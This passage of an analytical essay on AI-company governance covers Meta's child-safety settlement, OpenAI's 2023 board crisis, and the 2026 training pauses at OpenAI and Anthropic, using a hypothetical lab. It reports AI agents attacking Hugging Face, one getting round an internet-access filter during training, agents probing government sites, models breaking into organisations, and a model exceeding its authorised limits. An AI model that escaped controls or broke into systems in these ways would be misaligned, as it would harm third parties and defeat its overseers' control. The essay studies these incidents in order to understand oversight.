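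Arturo Béjar, another insider besides Haugen, had worked on safety at Meta for eight years. He testified that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences much more often than the company admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He also told the jury that Mark Zuckerberg was untruthful when he publicly denied that Meta put profits over safety, and discussed a post Zuckerberg wrote in reply to Haugen's disclosures, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*, concludes that whistleblowers who took documents and other former employees were both crucial to the attorneys general's cases.

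Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week. By then New Mexico had won judgments of more than $900 million against it in a separate case, and the states had argued that penalties in this one could reach hundreds of billions, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Haugen's documents probably helped start the investigation, or at least start it sooner, but Meta also had these other reasons to settle, and no one can say how much her documents contributed.

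Reports give different figures for the settlement because they count different things, but taken together the figures largely agree. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) separates a main agreement of up to $17.1 billion from one with Texas worth more than $1 billion. Ανατολή's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, says that part of the main sum settles claims over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that had collected Facebook users' data for election campaigns. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) and Meta (2026) distinguish guaranteed payments from those that depend on Meta's competitors.

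| What the figure covers | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Main agreement, child-safety claims only | $11.7 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Main agreement, including $459 million over Cambridge Analytica | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Both agreements, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Meta will pay in instalments over ten years. It says it will owe the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta denies wrongdoing. The judge approved the main agreement on the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

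### Did the disclosures make anyone safer?

Large payments don't show that the warnings reduced the harm. The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocks most use between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Béjar thinks these terms largely don't address the problems he described in court, such as the company's handling of reports about child predators. He said people would use Instagram a little less but "it will not be any safer", according to CNA's *Meta settlement falls short on teen mental health protections, whistleblower says*.

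One of the new rules requires Meta to hide the number of likes on posts from teenagers by default. Meta had tested this years earlier and found no change in users' overall well-being, while the number of daily users fell by about 0.09 per cent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied to Béjar that more remained to be done but that the changes were real and enforceable.

The independent auditor may matter more in the long run. The auditor will have access to Meta's records and staff and will report to a committee of attorneys general, so future employees with a concern may have someone outside the company to talk to. An insider at an AI company would value having such a contact, although this auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement, not to look for new dangers.

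The leak may also have made Meta's staff more guarded. According to MLex (2026), the states showed jurors a chat in which a member of Instagram's well-being team wrote about avoiding "more facebook files", a reference to the newspaper's 2021 series. They also questioned one of her colleagues about a decision to replace "worried" with "caring deeply", which the colleague thought meant the same thing. One chat is weak evidence, but it supports the worry that leaks discourage frank debate.

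The whole process took almost five years. The harm Haugen described was continuing, so a late remedy could still help some teenagers. At Larkfield, a court judgment after five years could not help people whom an attack had already killed.

### Judging a warning when nothing happens

Fraud leaves records that investigators can use years later to establish whether an accuser was right, but there is much less to examine when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. If Larkfield delays its model and no attack follows, the delay may have saved thousands of lives or wasted $1 billion. The year 2000 computer bug caused few serious failures after companies and governments had spent vast sums on preventing them, and people still disagree about whether that spending was necessary.

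Releasing the model wouldn't settle the argument either. Suppose the safety lead puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, the consultant puts it at 0.5 per cent, and an outsider thinks each is equally likely to be right. If Larkfield releases the model and nothing happens, the outsider's confidence in the safety lead should fall only from 50 per cent to about 49, because both experts thought an attack was unlikely. An attack would raise it to about 91 per cent, but by then it would be too late to act on the warning.

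A long record would be stronger evidence. If Larkfield released 50 models that the two experts had rated this way, and no attack followed any of them, confidence in the safety lead should fall to about 9 per cent. This assumes that the launches are independent and that the company goes ahead each time. If it stops the models she rates as most dangerous, which is the purpose of her job, the record will lack the cases that would best test her judgment.

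Famous cases can't replace such a record because they aren't typical. Lemoine attracted attention with an extraordinary claim, and Haugen with extraordinary documents. Most warnings are less dramatic, and many never become known outside the company.

People can check the facts behind a warning much sooner than its forecast. OpenAI employees reportedly warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and the company later largely conceded the point. An estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can't be checked in time to be useful. At Larkfield, a second laboratory could repeat the safety lead's tests to see whether the model helps untrained people, and other testers could try to get past the safeguards that reassured the consultant. If companies recorded every flag and the result of an independent retest, a few years of records could replace the invented 80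 and 10 per cent with real figures, at least for how often insiders are right about what a model can do.

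## What happens when safety action costs investors money?

Larkfield's directors can lawfully hold back a dangerous model, and a stockholder's lawsuit over the delay would probably fail. But the people who would lose money from the delay can resist it without suing. Investors can withhold funding, business partners can support a rival, and employees can leave. OpenAI's directors met this kind of resistance in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back.

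### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

At the time, a charity's board controlled OpenAI's business. Its six members were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024). McCauley later testified that she had joined an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

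Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a 2025 deposition, he said he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. AIChief, which draws on reporting by The Verge, dates the directors' decision to remove Altman to 16 November.

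| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Sutskever and the three outsiders sign a document that dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 November | The board announces the dismissal and removes Brockman as its chair; he resigns from the company |
| 18–19 November | Executives press for Altman's return; by Sutskever's account, the directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic; they replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch |
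| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who dismissed him lose their seats |

The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that the board acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Altman disputed testimony depicting him as dishonest.

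Safety was a smaller part of the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal than many people assumed. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the previous directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it.

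The directors did have complaints about how Altman handled safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes several times. These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director can think today's products are safe and still worry about relying on the chief executive to report a dangerous one.

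The evidence about the safety board has weaknesses. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he knew of the episode only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. David Schizer, a charities expert paid by Elon Musk's lawyers to testify, thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he assumed that Musk's side could prove the facts.

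Most of this testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before jurors could consider its merits, so no court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. Musk said he would appeal.

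### Why the board gave in

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had no vote, but it had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, so they could do similar work there without OpenAI's board. According to AIChief, Altman texted Murati that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rejected D'Angelo's proposed new line-up of directors.

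Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some signed the letter for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and said in his deposition that he was not worried about his own shares.

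The directors had also prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company. Lopatto (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he had told them their plan to announce his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

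The board published so little evidence that employees had to weigh a vague accusation against the possible loss of their company. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That view is defensible for a charity meant to benefit humanity, but it gave employees another reason to look for jobs elsewhere.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but needed the staff's cooperation to run the company without him. If Larkfield's directors changed their minds and delayed the launch, they would have a better chance of keeping their staff's cooperation, because they could show employees the reasons for the delay. They would also be wise to secure enough money to survive the delay before announcing it.

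### How shares affect what employees want

Owning shares does not always give employees a reason to oppose a delay. The delay would reduce Larkfield's value by one-sixtieth, which would cost the safety lead about $33,000 of her $2 million in shares. A 2 per cent chance of a disaster that made the shares worthless would cost her an expected $40,000. Even if she cared only about money, she would be slightly better off with the delay.

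That changes if she can sell soon after the launch. She would gain from the release, and whoever bought her shares would bear the loss if a disaster came later. A pending share sale can therefore lead employees to oppose a delay that they would support if they had to keep their shares.

Employees have the most to lose when a safety decision could destroy the company. If the delay had a 10 per cent chance of driving Larkfield out of business, perhaps because investors cancelled the next funding round, it would cost the safety lead an expected $200,000. OpenAI's staff faced a similar danger in 2023, which helps explain why so many of them opposed the board.

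Employees could use the same threat to stop a dangerous launch, since an AI company without its researchers is worth much less. But OpenAI's staff risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft was offering them jobs. Researchers who quit to slow development might also find work easily, but probably at a competitor racing to release its own model.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of danger for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

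On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, that was preparing its latest models for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the broader pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents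 in which agents had probed US government websites.

Days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

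| Action | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use (September) | An agent's escape from internet controls, or the probing of government sites | No fixed end; until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
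| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal tests | No new release date announced |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training (August) | Break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks |

In each case the company made the decision, but outsiders know little about who inside the company made it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not named the people behind its August slowdown, so it is unclear whether safety staff, the chief executive or a board committee had the most influence.

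Neither company has published the cost of its pauses, but OpenAI's revenue allows a rough estimate. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after Astra's launch, and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and was likely to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If the August pause had delayed that whole $20 billion increase by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $0.8 billion in revenue, less than 0.1 per cent of the $1.25 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking. The estimate leaves out idle computers and any lead lost to competitors, but it probably overstates the lost revenue because the pause covered only some training.

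A slowdown lasting years, or a decision to stop building stronger models, would be far more expensive for Anthropic than a pause of a few weeks, and much harder to survive. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, which Anthropic could pay from the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September. But the whole commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly to afford it.

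### A dropped pledge and a divided team

Anthropic had dropped its automatic pause in February, six months before its summer pause. According to Semafor, it would no longer stop without a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that stopping alone achieves little if other developers continue, and could make the world less safe if they are more careless.

That argument has some force. If a competitor will release a similar model a month later, Larkfield's delay may prevent only a month of danger. But in a close race every developer can make the same argument, so each might continue even if all of them would prefer to stop together.

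Anthropic's pause in August shows that the company could stop some work for a few weeks without the old pledge. The pledge would have mattered more if the missing safeguards had taken a year to build and a competitor had released its own model in the meantime. Investors and staff would then have pressed Anthropic's leaders hard to resume, and an earlier public promise would have helped the leaders refuse.

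OpenAI changed its safety teams at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical dangers and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams now handle separate dangers.

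OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining, and made it while preparing to sell shares to the public. The change could also improve safety, since a specialist who sits with the engineers may notice a problem sooner and get it fixed more easily. But the specialist may also work for a manager whose main task is to finish the product.

OpenAI had already dissolved two safety teams in 2024. The first was the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that it was acceptable for safety requirements to delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Later that year, OpenAI closed the second team, which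 prepared for highly capable AI. Campbell, who was on that team, testified that she left because she saw no opportunity to continue that kind of work at the company.

The August pause still happened, even though the preparedness team had been broken up a few weeks earlier. But the pause followed a famous attack, which made it a fairly easy test of the new arrangement. A biologist on a product team would find it harder to delay a launch over a danger that nobody outside the company had heard about.

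### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027. A listing gives investors more ways to sue. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over an important falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent or recklessness, but class actions under it are easier to bring against a listed company, because courts usually presume that investors relied on a market price that reflected the company's public statements.

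Delaying a model violates neither law. Suppose Larkfield were listed and announced a delay that cut its $60 billion value by 5 per cent. Stockholders would lose $3 billion on paper, but they could not sue without a misleading statement to base the case on. They would have a much better case if Larkfield had said the launch was on schedule after its directors had decided to postpone it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives executives a reason to announce a delay promptly, though it could also discourage them from promising investors an early launch date.

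Investors who buy later may find section 11 hard to use because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that they must show their shares came from the registered offering. About 3.6 billion of Anthropic's other shares could come onto the market before the general restrictions on selling end, according to The Tech Portal, and buyers may not be able to tell which kind they bought.

The public will learn more about expensive delays at a listed company than at a private one. American law bars a listed company from privately telling favoured investors about an important delay before it tells everyone else. Its quarterly and annual reports must also discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its finances. But it doesn't have to announce every failed safety test, and the reports might never mention a small delay or a dangerous test result that the company did not expect to affect its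 business. Anthropic's prospectus did warn that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Paypers.

Anthropic's listing has also made many of its staff rich on paper. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) forecast that it would create thousands of paper millionaires, including administrative staff. Most existing stockholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, but other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

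An employee with the average stake of about $44 million could therefore have sold $4.4 million of stock immediately. Even after tax, that would make resigning over a dangerous model much less frightening. But she would still have almost $40 million in Anthropic stock, and would lose about $4 million if the price fell 10 per cent before she could sell it. In the short term, a listing makes employees freer to leave but also more exposed to the cost of a delay. Once they can sell everything, they have less to lose from either a delay or a disaster the company later causes.

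Insider-trading law limits this freedom for the people who know most about a danger. If Larkfield were listed, the safety lead generally couldn't sell her shares while she knew of important test results that the public did not. Colleagues who had not seen the results could still sell, at a price that did not reflect the danger.

### How investors have reacted

There is little sign so far that investors punish short safety delays. Neither company had listed shares when the summer pauses began, so there was no stock price to show the market's immediate reaction. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion after the pauses. Investors may have disliked the delays but still paid more because revenue was growing so fast.

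In early October, before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, according to The Paypers. They lowered them again when technology stocks fell in early November. An analyst quoted in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) attributed the wider selling of AI stocks to fears of a bubble and doubts about financing and returns. Neither report cites safety delays as a cause.

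Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above its initial price range, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Those investors knew the company might put its mission before their profits. But they had not yet seen it give up a major product for that reason, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how they would react if it did.

### Do leaders choose safety, or do incidents force it on them?

All four of the 2026 actions came within three months of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provides the best evidence that companies need a public incident before they act. Its tests reportedly continued after two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. It paused after the attack, when Congress, journalists and customers wanted to know what it would do.

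Leaders still made some real choices. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, without any known attack by that model. Anthropic itself disclosed its models' break-ins, which increased the pressure on it to act. The Hugging Face attack may have persuaded executives of the danger as well as embarrassed them. In the spring, colleagues feared an escape by a group of agents, and by August it had happened. An executive who took the danger more seriously after that was responding to evidence, even if an earlier warning should have been enough.

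Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a pause that follows a public incident than one prompted by internal concerns. Suppose a company quietly delays ten models because of internal concerns and delays four after public incidents. If outsiders learn about all four of the public cases but only one of the quiet ones, 80 per cent of the delays they know about will have followed an incident, when the true share is 29 per cent. Anthropic mentioned a training delay in November, and there may be others that neither company has made public.

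In the known cases, public incidents seem to have strongly influenced when the companies acted, while their leaders decided how much to stop and for how long. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the dates and reasons for all their safety delays, including those that followed a private warning.

Larkfield's chief executive would have to delay under harder conditions, because his company has had no public incident.
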